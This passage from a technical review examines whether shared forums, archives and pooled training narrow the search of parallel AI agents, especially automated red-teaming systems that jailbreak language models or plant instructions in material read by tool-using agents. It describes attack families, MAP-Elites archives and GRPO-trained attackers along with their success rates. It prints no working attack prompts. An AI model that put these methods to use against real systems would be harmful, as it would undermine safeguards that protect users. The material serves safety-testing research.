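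For the sycophancy problem, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the set-up removed. Removing the forum also removed the leaderboard. Four other agents had written the literature survey, a summary of earlier research, before the search began.

| What the agents could use | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, no forum | 17.1% |
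| Forum and survey, no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the score by 6.2 points, but removing the internet raised it by 6.1. Each row in the table is a single run, and Chen and colleagues note that repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than the gaps between rows. The result is at most weak evidence that the forum helped. This was the only test in either study that removed the forum, and Chen and colleagues report only scores for it, so it can't show whether the forum affected variety.

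In the main runs, which all had the forum, agents working on the same problem converged on one training method. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature on each problem, which is consistent with the favoured method differing between problems. But all five agents read the same survey, read the same forum and ran on the same model, and any of these could have produced the convergence.

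Chen and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the agents' ideas doesn't correlate with performance. Across the ten problems, breadth stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence, because a best-so-far score can never fall, whatever happens to breadth. In their appendix, they interpret the same data the opposite way, noting that the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, when most of the searches were still exploring. Neither interpretation shows whether a more varied team would have done better.

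### Why different directions helped only once

The August study also repeated the test of different starting directions, with more runs. Chen and colleagues used seven ideas from experienced human researchers for making a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. They ran seven teams without a human idea, seven in which all five agents started from the same idea, and seven in which each agent started from a different one. The three groups performed about equally well, though the teams without human ideas did slightly better.

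Using five different ideas instead of one widened the search at first. Entropy across eight method families began at 1.9 bits with five ideas and 1.5 bits with one, equivalent to about 3.7 and 2.8 equally common families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 families.

The directions agents received may explain part of the difference from April. The April agents were each given a vague area to explore, while the August agents were given a complete method to implement and improve, and could abandon it if another clearly did better. An agent can finish testing one method in a few attempts, but an area such as interpretability leaves room for many. During development, Wen and colleagues found that giving agents specific ideas worked much worse than giving them vague directions,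 although Claude had written those ideas.

The August agents may also have been more influenced by the leading method. They began every proposal in a fresh session, with a note of their own past attempts, and read the survey and the leaderboard before choosing what to try, while the April agents organised their own work. No experiment varied how often agents looked at the leaderboard, so this is a guess.

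The problems differed too. For jailbreaks, the standard methods in the literature may already have been close to the best possible with a small model and half an hour of training, in which case steering agents toward other methods would add little. In April, the methods that agents chose by default left a lot of room for improvement, so directions that kept some agents away from those methods could help.

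The August result is the more reliable of the two because it compared seven teams per group, but it covers only one problem and one target model. The difference in score in April was large, but there was only one team on each side, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was luck.

The August result is less discouraging for a red team because Chen and colleagues wanted one good method, whereas a red team would also keep the varied findings from the first few attempts. It could also give the branches new directions whenever they begin to converge.

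In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had a separate model reject proposals throughout the run if it did not consider them surprising enough given the published research. The sycophancy score rose from 23% to 34%, and the power-seeking score stayed at 41%. The model compared proposals with the literature, not with one another, so five agents could still have converged on the same surprising idea.

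### Measuring variety with and without sharing

The clearest evidence that sharing can narrow a search comes from *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026), which tested models from different families on 11 optimisation tasks with equal budgets. The models found structurally different solutions at first, but once they read one another's complete solutions, their proposals converged within one round. This convergence cannot be due to a shared model, because the agents ran on different ones. Agents mostly stayed close to the first solution they saw.

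Smaller exchanges may do less damage than sharing a complete solution. *Ask on Demand* (2026) tested a system in which an agent could ask a question when it needed something. A small trained model approved or refused each question, and one other agent answered each approved question from its own history. Three agents worked on each task, which involved either using several office and household apps or finding a product in an online shop.

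The paper measures variety in two ways. Let Eᵢ be the set of app functions or products that agent i looked at. Diversity is the average over all pairs of agents of

1 − |Eᵢ ∩ Eⱼ| / |Eᵢ ∪ Eⱼ|,

and coverage is the size of the union of all the sets. The two can move in opposite directions. Two agents that look at ten different products each have a diversity of 1 and a coverage of 20. If each looks at 30 products and 20 of them are the same, diversity falls to 0.5 but coverage rises to 40.

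On the app tasks, agents that could ask questions had higher average diversity than separate agents and about the same coverage. With the larger of two models, they completed 62.8% of the tasks, compared with 53.9% for separate agents. In the shop, their diversity was slightly lower, meaning their paths overlapped more, but together they looked at more products. So sharing didn't necessarily narrow the search.

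This is close to the comparison a red team needs, because coverage is counted in the same way as the failure families that at least one branch finds. But looking at a product is more like trying an attack than finding a failure. The system also deliberately limited communication, so the result may not apply to branches that broadcast every success.

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes an experiment in which six isolated agents tried to improve the training of a small language model. Those that made progress took entirely different paths and ended with incompatible versions, which the paper describes as a drawback of isolation. The best isolated agent reached 0.9833 bits per byte, where lower is better, and the full team reached 0.9777. The isolated agents ran 50 experiments and the team ran 71, so the scores are not a fair comparison. Incompatibility would matter less to a red team, since its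 findings don't have to work together in one program.

Showing agents how concentrated their search has become might also help to broaden it. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents for nearly 12 days on setting up a new language model from the weights of existing ones. The agents published to a common record and chose their own work. After several days, more than a third of their activity went into one cluster of ideas, and the best score had stalled. The researchers then added a view showing neglected ideas and told eight agents to consult it. Within hours, those agents had their first success with a neglected part of the model, which led to a new best score.

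The new prompt may have mattered as much as the new view, and the experiment had no group without a common record. Whether the search looked concentrated also depended on the threshold for grouping ideas. The researchers grouped ideas whose descriptions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. At the system's default of 0.90, the largest cluster would have held only about 8% of the activity, and the search would have looked well spread out.

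### The comparison that is missing

The trials' results on speed are fairly consistent. The best result from a team that shares is usually better than the best from the same number of agents working alone, if the team has enough time and can check its progress. The results on variety depend on what the agents share. Reading complete solutions made different models' work more alike, but asking occasional questions did not reduce what a team covered. None of the trials counted how many different failures the agents found in a target.

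| Trial | Set-ups compared | Variety measured |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | No sharing; sharing with instructions to differ | None |
| *AReaL-RSI* | No sharing; sharing; sharing with roles | None |
| Wen and colleagues | Sharing with one prompt; sharing with different directions | Families of ideas |
| Chen and colleagues, forum test | Sharing; no sharing | None |
| Chen and colleagues, starting ideas | Sharing with no human idea, one or five | Families of ideas |
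| *Ask on Demand* | No sharing; several forms of sharing | Functions or products visited |

No trial in the table includes agents that have different directions and share nothing, so it is unclear whether a forum undoes the variety that different directions create. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) partly addresses this question by grouping the agents' written proposals into clusters. In one run, agents saw only the current best score from earlier trials. The paper also tested ten agents that had identical prompts and built on one another's work, and attributes the concentration of their ideas to the prompts. But its clusters group proposals with similar wording about how to train a model, and are very different from failure families.

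A red team could run the full comparison with four groups of teams, combining the same or different directions with a forum or no forum. The comparison would need the usual controls, blind sorting of the findings into failure families, and several teams in each group to show how much results vary by chance.

Suppose that teams whose branches all had the same direction found eight families of failures on average without a forum and five with it, and that teams whose branches had different directions found ten without it and nine with it. The forum would then reduce the average by three families in the first case and one in the second. A red team with those results could keep its forum and lose little breadth if it gave each branch its own direction.

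## Red-team systems with a common archive or memory

Agents that read a common forum can converge on one method, and giving them different starting directions prevented this in only one of two studies. Some red-team systems separate kinds of attack more permanently by storing them in a grid of categories, where a new attack can replace an old one only within its own category. Every branch can then read the whole store without the most successful kind of attack displacing the others.

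Other systems keep a single memory of past attacks, strategies or explanations. Researchers have tested several of these designs on red-teaming by removing or reorganising part of the memory. But most of the tests measured attack success more carefully than the range of failures found, and in most of the systems the memory carries findings from earlier attempts to later ones, not between branches running at the same time.

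### How MAP-Elites works

The grid comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. The user first chooses descriptors, features for sorting candidates. For attacks on a language model, these might be the attack style and the kind of harm in the response. Each combination of style and harm is a cell in the grid, and the algorithm stores the best attack it has found for each cell.

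The search starts with a few attacks in the grid. In each cycle, it picks a filled cell at random, makes an altered copy of the attack there, scores the copy and works out which cell the copy belongs to. If that cell is empty, the copy goes in, however low its score. If the cell already holds an attack, only the higher-scoring of the two stays.

In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, all candidates compete for the same places, which can lead to premature convergence. In MAP-Elites, a role-play attack on fraud can displace only another role-play attack on fraud, however good it is. Every filled cell also has the same chance of supplying the parent, which helps preserve variety because a cell with hundreds of successes gets no more descendants than a cell with one.

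Two measures describe the state of the grid. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang and colleagues write R for the archive, B for the set of all cells, and r(x, y) for the judge's score of attack x and response y, which lies between 0 and 1. With one attack per cell,

archive coverage = |R| / |B| and QD-score = Σ r(x, y),

where the sum runs over the attacks in the archive. The QD-score rises when the search fills a new cell and when it improves an attack in an old one. Archive coverage is the share of the designer's cells that contain an attack, not the share of the target's failures that the search has found.

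### A small invented grid

Suppose four branches share a grid of three attack styles and three kinds of harm, and each branch takes one turn. The table shows the score in each cell, with an arrow where the score changed.

| | Fraud | Privacy | Defamation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.60 | empty → 0.70 |
| Translation | 0.30 → 0.55 | empty → 0.20 | empty |
| Slow escalation | empty | 0.40 | empty |

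Three of the branches happen to draw the same parent, the role-play attack on fraud. One improves it, another adapts it to defamation, and the third turns it into a translation attack. The fourth branch starts from the escalation attack on privacy and produces a weak translation attack, which goes into an empty cell. Archive coverage rises from four of nine cells to six, and the QD-score from 2.20 to 3.40.

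The strongest attack has influenced three branches, but the weaker styles are still available for others to build on. A plain pool with room for only the four highest-scoring attacks would keep those scoring 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, all of which are role-play attacks. It would lose the translation and escalation attacks after a single turn.

Wang and colleagues describe some systems that train attackers using a pool much like this. Those systems reject a new prompt if its wording or embedding is too close to one already in the pool. When the pool is full, they delete the lowest-scoring prompt, whatever kind of attack it is, so the pool can still lose a whole style of attack.

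If the judge confirms a failure only when the score is above 0.5, just four of the six filled cells in this small grid contain findings. Archive coverage should therefore have a minimum score, because otherwise a search can raise coverage by filling cells with attacks that don't work.

### A hundred times as many prompts

Rainbow Teaming brought MAP-Elites to red-teaming in 2024, using a language model to rewrite prompts. It kept one prompt in each cell of the archive and used a model to compare each new prompt with the one already there. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) argues that this discards too much, because a prompt that loses the comparison could still be a useful parent for later prompts.

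Their system lets a cell hold any number of prompts. In each iteration it picks a parent prompt, changes the parent's categories at random to choose a target cell, and has a language model write 20 candidates for that cell. It drops candidates whose wording overlaps too much and sends the rest to the model under test. A judge estimates the probability that each response is unsafe. The system adds every prompt whose response scores above 0.6 to the cell and never removes any.

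RainbowPlus produced an average of 10,418 unique prompts in 1,000 iterations against Ministral-8B, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. On one set of starting prompts, its success rate was 95.55%, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. The 95.55% figure counts only the top-scoring prompt in each cell. The rate is 91.65% using the median prompt from each cell and 87.39% using all prompts.

RainbowPlus is clearly ahead on all of these figures, though the difference in admission rules probably explains part of the gap. RainbowPlus admits only prompts that its judge scores above 0.6, and these are likely to succeed again in the final test. Rainbow Teaming compares prompts in pairs with no minimum score, so it can keep the better of two prompts that both fail.

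The difference in the number of prompts is much less informative. Rainbow Teaming could store at most 100 prompts, one for each cell in its grid, while RainbowPlus stored about 104 per cell. "Unique" here means only that the prompts are worded differently, so RainbowPlus's 10,418 prompts could expose many more failure families than Rainbow Teaming's 100 or could expose no more.

Dang and colleagues also measured diversity, as one minus the overlap in individual words between prompts. With one prompt per cell, both methods scored 0.84 on Ministral-8B. RainbowPlus scored 0.01 or 0.02 higher on two of the other targets and 0.06 lower on the third. So with the same number of prompts per cell, RainbowPlus had a much higher success rate and about the same variety of wording. They didn't calculate the score for the full set of 10,418 prompts because comparing that many would have taken too much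 computation.

Keeping every prompt may also weaken the grid's protection against narrowing. RainbowPlus draws its parents uniformly from the archive. If every prompt is equally likely to be drawn, a cell with 500 prompts supplies fifty times as many parents as a cell with ten, and the easiest kind of attack regains some of the advantage that MAP-Elites removes. RainbowPlus would still aim many of the offspring at other cells, because it chooses target cells at random.

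### Failures the categories do not separate

An archive can preserve only the differences that its descriptors capture. If the target checks only the latest message for harmful intent, all six attacks in the invented grid may belong to one failure family, even though they fill six cells.

The opposite mistake, putting two different weaknesses in the same cell, is harder to notice. Suppose one role-play attack on fraud works because the target ignores earlier messages, and another works because the target accepts any user's claim to be a bank employee. Both go in the cell for role-play and fraud. If the grid keeps one attack per cell, the better attack replaces the other, and later branches can no longer build on the weakness that the discarded attack exposed. A log of all findings would still contain both attacks, but neither the grid nor its coverage would show that they exposed different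 weaknesses.

New kinds of attack cause a similar problem. In Wang and colleagues' system, the judge must assign every attack to one of eleven styles, with no "other" option. An attack in an unanticipated style therefore goes into the cell of whichever known style seems closest, where it competes with ordinary examples of that style. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing categories by hand makes it hard to adapt to attacks and harms outside those categories.

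The accuracy of the labels matters too. Wang and colleagues' judge classifies each attack after the attacker has written it, whereas RainbowPlus files each prompt in the cell the language model was told to write for. If the model was told to write a slang prompt but wrote a role-play prompt, RainbowPlus still files it as slang.

Descriptors that come from the target itself avoid some of these problems. ASPIRE, a system by He and colleagues, looks for ways to plant instructions in material that an office or shopping agent reads. The agents in its tests had 90 tools that could change something, for example by sending an email or moving money, and ASPIRE exploited 52 of them. It exploited 25 of 27 in the AgentDojo environments and 27 of 63 in the more complicated AgentDyn environments.

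These figures have a known total, so a developer can see which 38 tools the search never exploited. But they don't measure coverage of failure families, because a single weakness may affect ten tools and a tool with one finding may have other weaknesses. A tool with no findings may be safe or just hard to reach.

### Four attackers with one archive

Wang and colleagues' system is the clearest example here of parallel branches that share an archive. It trains four attacker models at the same time against one target. The archive is a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells, and each cell can hold several attacks. When a cell is full, a new attack must score higher than the lowest-scoring one to replace it.

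Wang and colleagues divide the eleven styles among the four attackers, so each has two or three. An attacker trains only on its own styles and reads only from the archive cells for those styles. About half the time it writes a new attack, and otherwise it trains on an old one from the archive. Every 400 training steps, the system reassigns the styles. The attackers take turns, and each gets the unassigned style it currently produces most.

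Findings can still pass from one attacker to another in two ways. First, an attacker assigned role-play may write slang by accident. The judge files the result under slang, and the attacker assigned slang can then train on it. Second, an attacker can take over a style from another and inherit all the attacks stored there. In both cases, the receiver gets examples only for a style it is already working on or has just taken over, so a run of successes with role-play cannot draw the other three attackers toward role-play.

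The full system raised the QD-score by 25.97% and archive coverage by 27.63% compared with leading earlier methods. If these are relative gains from the same comparisons, the average score per filled cell was about 1% lower (1.2597 / 1.2763 ≈ 0.987). Nearly all of the gain in QD-score would then have come from filling more cells rather than from finding stronger attacks for the same cells.

This shows that parallel attackers can share an archive and still cover many categories, but not that sharing caused the improvement. The system also used several attackers instead of one, gave them different styles, and rewarded attacks for matching the requested categories. A direct test would keep these features but give each attacker its own archive. If coverage stayed the same, the benefit would have come from the division of work or the reward. If coverage fell, the exchange of misfiled and inherited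 attacks must have helped.

### Removing or reorganising the memory

Four other studies report ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) compares two ways to organise the same list of strategies. AutoRedTeamer (Zhou and colleagues) records which attacks have worked. ASPIRE keeps a map of the current target and advice from earlier runs. Mao and colleagues store explanations of why attacks succeed, and count an explanation as effective if it leads to at least one success on new tasks.

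The table gives the first-named version's figures first. The results for Mao and colleagues are averages over 18 combinations of target and task.

| Study | Versions compared | Success | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Strategy tree; flat list (target GPT-4o) | 87.6%; 71.8% | Spread of strategies 2.705; 2.538 |
| Zhou and colleagues | With memory; without | 69%; 43% | Not measured |
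| He and colleagues, memory | With advice from earlier runs; without | 52.4%; 45.0% | Not reported |
| He and colleagues, search modes | Explore and exploit; explore only; exploit only | 52.4%; 40.0%; 45.5% | 96; 81; 24 distinct vulnerabilities |
| Mao and colleagues, confirmation | Repeated confirmation; one success | 47.0%; 43.0% | 5.4; 4.6 effective explanations |
| Mao and colleagues, audits | Regular audits; none | 47.0%; 41.2% | 5.4; 4.2 effective explanations |

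The table doesn't show whether sharing narrows a search. The full system had more breadth wherever a study measured it, but only two of the six comparisons removed a memory, and neither of those reports breadth. The other four changed how the system organised or used its record.

#### Memories that raised success

For each new test case, AutoRedTeamer searches its memory for similar past cases and the attack combinations that worked on them. Without this memory, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 69% to 43%, and the average number of model calls per case rose from 16 to 24. Choosing attacks at random gave a success rate of 12%.

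These tests used 240 harmful requests, so attacks succeeded on roughly 166 requests with memory and 103 without. Memory widened the results in the limited sense that the target failed on more kinds of request. But attacks can exploit the same weakness for different requests, so one reliable combination of attacks might account for most of the extra successes.

Zhou and colleagues compare which attacks the system chose for the first and last tenth of the requests against another model, Llama-3.1-70B. They describe the later choices as more diverse, because rarely used attacks became more common, but they also say that the system came to favour cheap and effective attacks. Both trends could occur together for a while, but in a long run the preference for cheap and effective attacks would probably dominate. They report no diversity score, and no equivalent chart for the version without memory,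 so it's impossible to tell whether the memory widened or narrowed the choice of attacks.

ASPIRE's memory stores lessons rather than attacks. After a run, ASPIRE looks for turning points, such as a recovery after switching to a different source of planted text, and stores a lesson with the conditions in which it applies. A lesson may recommend a tactic or warn against one. In later runs, ASPIRE retrieves the relevant lessons and weakens or ignores any that conflict with evidence from the new target.

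He and colleagues tested this memory with four attacker models in two sets of environments. Success rose in all eight comparisons, by 5.5 to 8.5 points. The advice might well increase breadth, since it includes when to abandon a route the search has exhausted. They record how each turning point changed coverage, but they give the number of distinct vulnerabilities only for the system with memory, so the effect on breadth remains a guess.

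#### A tree and a flat list

TreeTeaming attacks models that accept both images and text. A language model called the orchestrator invents attack strategies and places each one in a tree, under a broader category that either exists already or is created for it. The flat version has no categories, but the orchestrator still sees every earlier strategy and still has to invent a new one. Both versions therefore share the same findings and are intended to differ only in how they arrange them.

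The tree scored higher on both success and diversity against all three targets. Its success rate was 1.6 points higher on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 4.2 points higher on Gemma3-27B and 15.8 points higher on GPT-4o. Its diversity score was higher by 0.117, 0.123 and 0.167, respectively. That score measures how evenly the strategies' embeddings are spread out, and doesn't convert easily into a number of strategies. Li and colleagues give a single result for each version and target, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

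Li and colleagues argue that a flat list leads to "strategy collapse", in which new strategies are small variations on old ones. Categories make the orchestrator check whether an idea is new or another example of something it has tried. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the diversity scores. The researchers extend the criticism to AutoRedTeamer and other systems with flat libraries, but their experiment tested only a flat version of their own system.

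Even that flat version had a safeguard against concentrating on one success. TreeTeaming refines an old strategy only if its success rate is above a threshold,

τ = max{0.4 × (1 − N/15), 0.1},

where N is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the maximum. With three strategies, the threshold is 32%. By the twelfth it has fallen to its minimum of 10%. The system can also refine each strategy only twice. If no strategy qualifies, the orchestrator has to invent another, so a single very successful strategy cannot absorb the whole budget. A flat memory without such limits might have narrowed much more.

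#### A memory ablation that kept the memory

In the ablation that Mao and colleagues call "without memory", the system still read its stored explanations and its log of earlier attempts, but it accepted an explanation after only one successful attack. Normally, an explanation needs at least three confirmations and few enough refutations. The ablation reduced breadth. The number of effective explanations fell in 12 of the 18 combinations, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

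The result is therefore about quality control. Accepting explanations sooner should give the system more of them, but fewer worked on new tasks. That count also depends on which explanations the system selects. It selects one for each new task and makes one attempt, so an explanation it never selects cannot count as effective. Some explanations missing from the count may have described real weaknesses, but the system selected less reliable ones instead.

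Another ablation by Mao and colleagues, more relevant to sharing, removed the system's audits. After every ten attempts, a separate agent reads the whole record and looks for gaps in coverage, poor hypotheses, attacks that fool only the judge, and explanations that might work together. It sends its comments to the agent that proposes the next hypothesis. Removing these audits lowered the average number of effective explanations from 5.4 to 4.2. In one combination, success during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new tasks dropped by 17.8 points and the number of effective explanations fell from ten to seven.

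This suggests that reading the full record can widen a search when the reader is looking for what is missing. But the audits had several purposes, so removing the audits doesn't show which purpose mattered. Better hypotheses alone could have produced more effective explanations.

Effective explanations are closer to failure families than prompts or attack styles are, but each of Mao and colleagues' eight families contains between 2 and 29 explanations. The effective number of families is about 6.6, so no family dominates the combined set. A single search found 3.6 families on average. The searches attacked different targets, so the wider range of the combined set doesn't show that keeping the searches separate helped. Mao and colleagues don't report the number of families for the ablations.

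### Using a record to avoid repetition

ASPIRE gives the clearest comparison between building on known leads and searching for new ones. It has two language-model experts. The explore expert proposes tests for harms the search has not yet produced, and the exploit expert repeats, repairs and extends promising tests. He et al. count two vulnerabilities as distinct if they differ in consequence, injection method or the place where the attacker plants the text.

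With the exploit expert alone, 45.5% of tests succeeded, but they revealed only 24 distinct vulnerabilities. With the explore expert alone, 40.0% succeeded and revealed 81. A red team that compared only success rates would have preferred the exploit expert.

The exploit-only version is an extreme case because it could use only the leads from an initial inspection of the target. Its results were narrow because of that limit, not because it received another branch's findings. They still show what might happen if every branch responded to shared findings by refining them.

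With both experts, the success rate rose to 52.4% and the number of vulnerabilities to 96. This may be because each expert could use what the other had learned, but it could also be because the full system made more attempts. Each expert proposes up to eight tests per round for eight rounds. If the single-expert versions kept that quota, they could run up to 64 tests each, while the full system could run up to 128.

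The two experts share a graph that shows which routes from planted text to harmful action have worked, which have failed and which nobody has tried, but they use it for opposite purposes. The exploit expert looks for successes to extend. The explore expert has instructions to leave confirmed vulnerabilities alone, avoid repeating harms on the list of known harms, and reserve one test in each round for a harm that is not on it.

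He and colleagues also removed the graph, and the success rate fell to zero. This result can't show how sharing affected breadth, because there were no findings left to compare. The graph also contains ASPIRE's initial map of the target, so removing it took away much more than communication between the experts.

Mao and colleagues' system has four modes. In explore mode, the agent that writes the hypothesis sees only how many explanations the record contains and which categories of harm already have a success. In exploit mode, it sees one successful explanation in detail. About 38% of all attempts used explore mode.

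Hiding the explanations from exploring agents is a sensible precaution, because models from different families converged within one round after reading each other's complete solutions. An agent can use the counts to see where others have been without seeing a solution to imitate. Mao and colleagues didn't test a version in which exploring agents could read everything, so the benefit of this precaution is unknown.

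### Earlier attempts and simultaneous branches

Most of these systems work sequentially. RainbowPlus, for example, evaluates a batch of prompts together but finishes each iteration before starting the next. TreeTeaming runs many samples of a strategy in parallel but develops only one strategy per round. AutoRedTeamer carries its memory from earlier test cases to later ones and can carry it into another session. Mao and colleagues run their attempts one after another, and ASPIRE passes advice from finished runs to new ones.

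The two experts in He and colleagues' ASPIRE come closer to parallel branches, since they work on the same target and read each other's results. But the published algorithm runs their tests one after another and updates the graph after each test. Only Wang and colleagues' four attackers clearly search at the same time.

Memory can still narrow a sequential search, because an early success may influence every later attempt, just as a success on a forum may influence every other branch. However, a sequential search has the result of each attempt before it selects the next. Parallel branches must select attempts while others are still running, so they can duplicate work even when each is searching for something new.

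The invented grid began with five empty cells. One branch working alone could fill them in turn. Suppose that four branches read the grid at the same moment and each picks an empty cell at random. If n cells are empty and k branches choose, the expected number of different cells they pick is

n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^k).

If four branches each choose one of five cells independently at random, they cover about 2.95 different cells on average, so about one of the four attempts is a duplicate. Duplication can be worse if all the branches follow the same rule, such as "choose the most neglected cell", because they may all pick the same one. If each branch claims a cell before starting, and the others can see the claim, the four branches work on four different cells.

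## Attackers trained on the pooled results of all branches

Training an attacker by reinforcement learning on earlier results changes the model that writes its next attack. The attacker therefore can't set those results aside, whereas a branch that only reads them in a shared archive can still try something else.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In Tava's experiments, each update combines the results of 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests. If each request counts as a branch, this resembles an island model in which every island sends migrants to every other after each generation and all migrants are accepted. Attackers trained with this extreme form of sharing do narrow their search. But Tava's attackers also earned rewards only for success, which could narrow a search even without sharing.

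### How an update shifts probability

Tava used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Let rᵢ be 1 if attack i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the 16 attacks on that request. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the group has no effect.

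If k of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k) and each failure −√(k/(16 − k)). Suppose eight attacks put the request in a story and four succeed, while the other eight ask for a translation and two succeed. Each success then has an advantage of 1.29 and each failure −0.77, so the average advantage is +0.26 for stories and −0.26 for translations. The update will tend to make translation attacks rarer, even though they work a quarter of the time and may expose a different weakness.

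The penalty also grows as stories make up more of the group. When they are 14 of the 16 attacks and success rates are unchanged, the average advantage of a translation attack is about −0.44. The formula favors an approach that succeeds more often than the rest of the group and ignores how similar the successes are. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that this objective "provides no gradient toward alternative strategies".

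GRPO can still reinforce a new idea if it produces the only success on a difficult request, since a lone success among 16 attacks has an advantage of 3.87. This also means that lucky successes have a large influence early in training, when most requests have few successes or none.

The method limits how fast the attacker changes in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of any word fragment by more than about 20% in one update, and a small penalty discourages the attacker from departing from the original model. Neither rewards an attack for being different from the others.

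### Three runs that ended narrower

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their trained attacker kept returning to a few ways of framing a request. Tava tried to reproduce this with openly available models. After every second attacker update, the target was also trained to refuse attacks that had worked. Tava tested the attacker against the original target on 26 requests that were not in the attacker's training set. The table shows attack diversity retention (ADR), which is the spread of attacks on the same request compared with the untrained attacker's, and the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded.

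| | After 8 updates | After 16 updates | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | ADR 1.08; success 42% | ADR 0.67; success 92% | ADR 0.63; success 85% |
| Run 2 | ADR 0.84; success 4% | ADR 0.77; success 38% | ADR 0.61; success 58% |
| Run 3 | ADR 0.79; success 35% | ADR 0.79; success 58% | ADR 0.63; success 77% |

In two of the runs, diversity rose before it fell. ADR reached 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and 1.66 after the second in run 2. The weight GRPO gives to lone successes may have contributed to the rise by drawing the attacker toward several different ideas at once, but early updates were also erratic. The decision to stop at 24 updates came after ADR had fallen clearly below Tava's threshold of 0.75 in every run, so the final figures may slightly overstate the decline.

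The mix of successful attacks also changed. Tava's software assigned each success to one of seven attack families. The next table compares the first three training batches of each run with the last three, which makes 13,824 attacks in each period. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| Attack family | Successes, first three batches | Successes, last three batches |
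|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical or fictional framing | 78 (14.4%) | 3,550 (63.2%) |
| Change of format | 288 (53.2%) | 880 (15.7%) |
| Overriding instructions | 91 (16.8%) | 430 (7.7%) |
| Harmless-looking context | 56 (10.4%) | 620 (11.1%) |
| Role-play | 21 (3.9%) | 120 (2.2%) |
| Disguised wording | 3 (0.6%) | 6 (0.1%) |
| Claims of authority | 4 (0.7%) | 0 (0.0%) |

One family came to account for a much larger share of the findings. Even so, at least five of the seven families produced more successes than before, from the same number of attacks and against a target that had been learning to resist them. A red team that had kept only the last three batches would have lost little except the claims-of-authority family. The extra successes may not expose any extra weaknesses, though, because the families group attacks rather than weaknesses, and more of the later attacks were near-copies of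 one another.

A red team that trains an attacker should keep the findings from the whole run, not just those from the final model, because the early ones may be the most varied.

### Looking for the cause

In his second study, Tava considered six possible causes of the narrowing, including the target learning to block all but a few kinds of attack. Some attacks might also work better than others on this target and judge, and the reward might then make them more common. The program selects at most 512 attacks from each batch for training, and it might select too many of some kinds. A few very large updates might leave the attacker producing only a narrow range of attacks. Or the embedding measure might be reacting to something other than narrowing, such as longer attacks.

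He trained three attackers with the same random seed. The first faced a target that kept learning, as in the first study. The second faced a frozen target. The third faced a target that kept learning, but the attacker had half the learning rate.

| | Learning target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
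| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

The attacker narrowed sooner against the frozen target, so narrowing doesn't require a changing target. If anything, changes to the target seem to have delayed it. Lopsided selection is also an unlikely cause, because the selected attacks were 98% to 101% as varied as the full batch. Very large updates are unlikely to be the main cause, because the attacker with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost 30% of its spread. Attack length explained only part of the narrowing.

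That leaves differences in success and the resulting differences in reward. Tava compared each attack with the most similar attack on the same request in the previous batch. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. This difference was about the same whether the target was frozen or learning. Successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, including the first. Rewarding them would likely narrow the range of attacks the attacker produces.

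One four-word opening gradually came to start most of the attacks. With the learning target, the most common opening accounted for 7% to 16% of attacks in updates 7 to 11 and 83% to 88% in the last four updates. In the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the others 52%. The attacker had largely stopped using attacks that worked about half the time, as would be expected from GRPO's comparison of attacks within groups.

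The opening also spread across requests. Attacks on different requests became more alike, and their mean embedding distance fell from 0.232 to 0.136. Pooled weights would produce this if a trick learned on one request carried over to the rest. But it might also have happened without pooling, because 96 separate attackers, all copies of one model facing one target, could have found the same opening independently.

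Tava trained only one attacker under each condition, and chance clearly mattered. The first two attackers had identical set-ups for two updates, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The earlier study's three runs also had a learning target, so they offer a partial check. Their ADRs at update 12 were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. Averaging these with Tava's 0.891 gives 0.76, which shrinks the gap from the frozen target from about 0.40 to 0.27. The delay is probably real, but smaller than the single comparison suggests.

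The half-speed attacker's ADR of 0.995 after 12 updates can also mislead, because few of its attacks worked at that point and much of its apparent variety came from having learned less. When Tava compared the three attackers at success rates of 40% to 50%, the half-speed attacker's average ADR was 0.75, between 0.93 for the learning target and 0.68 for the frozen one.

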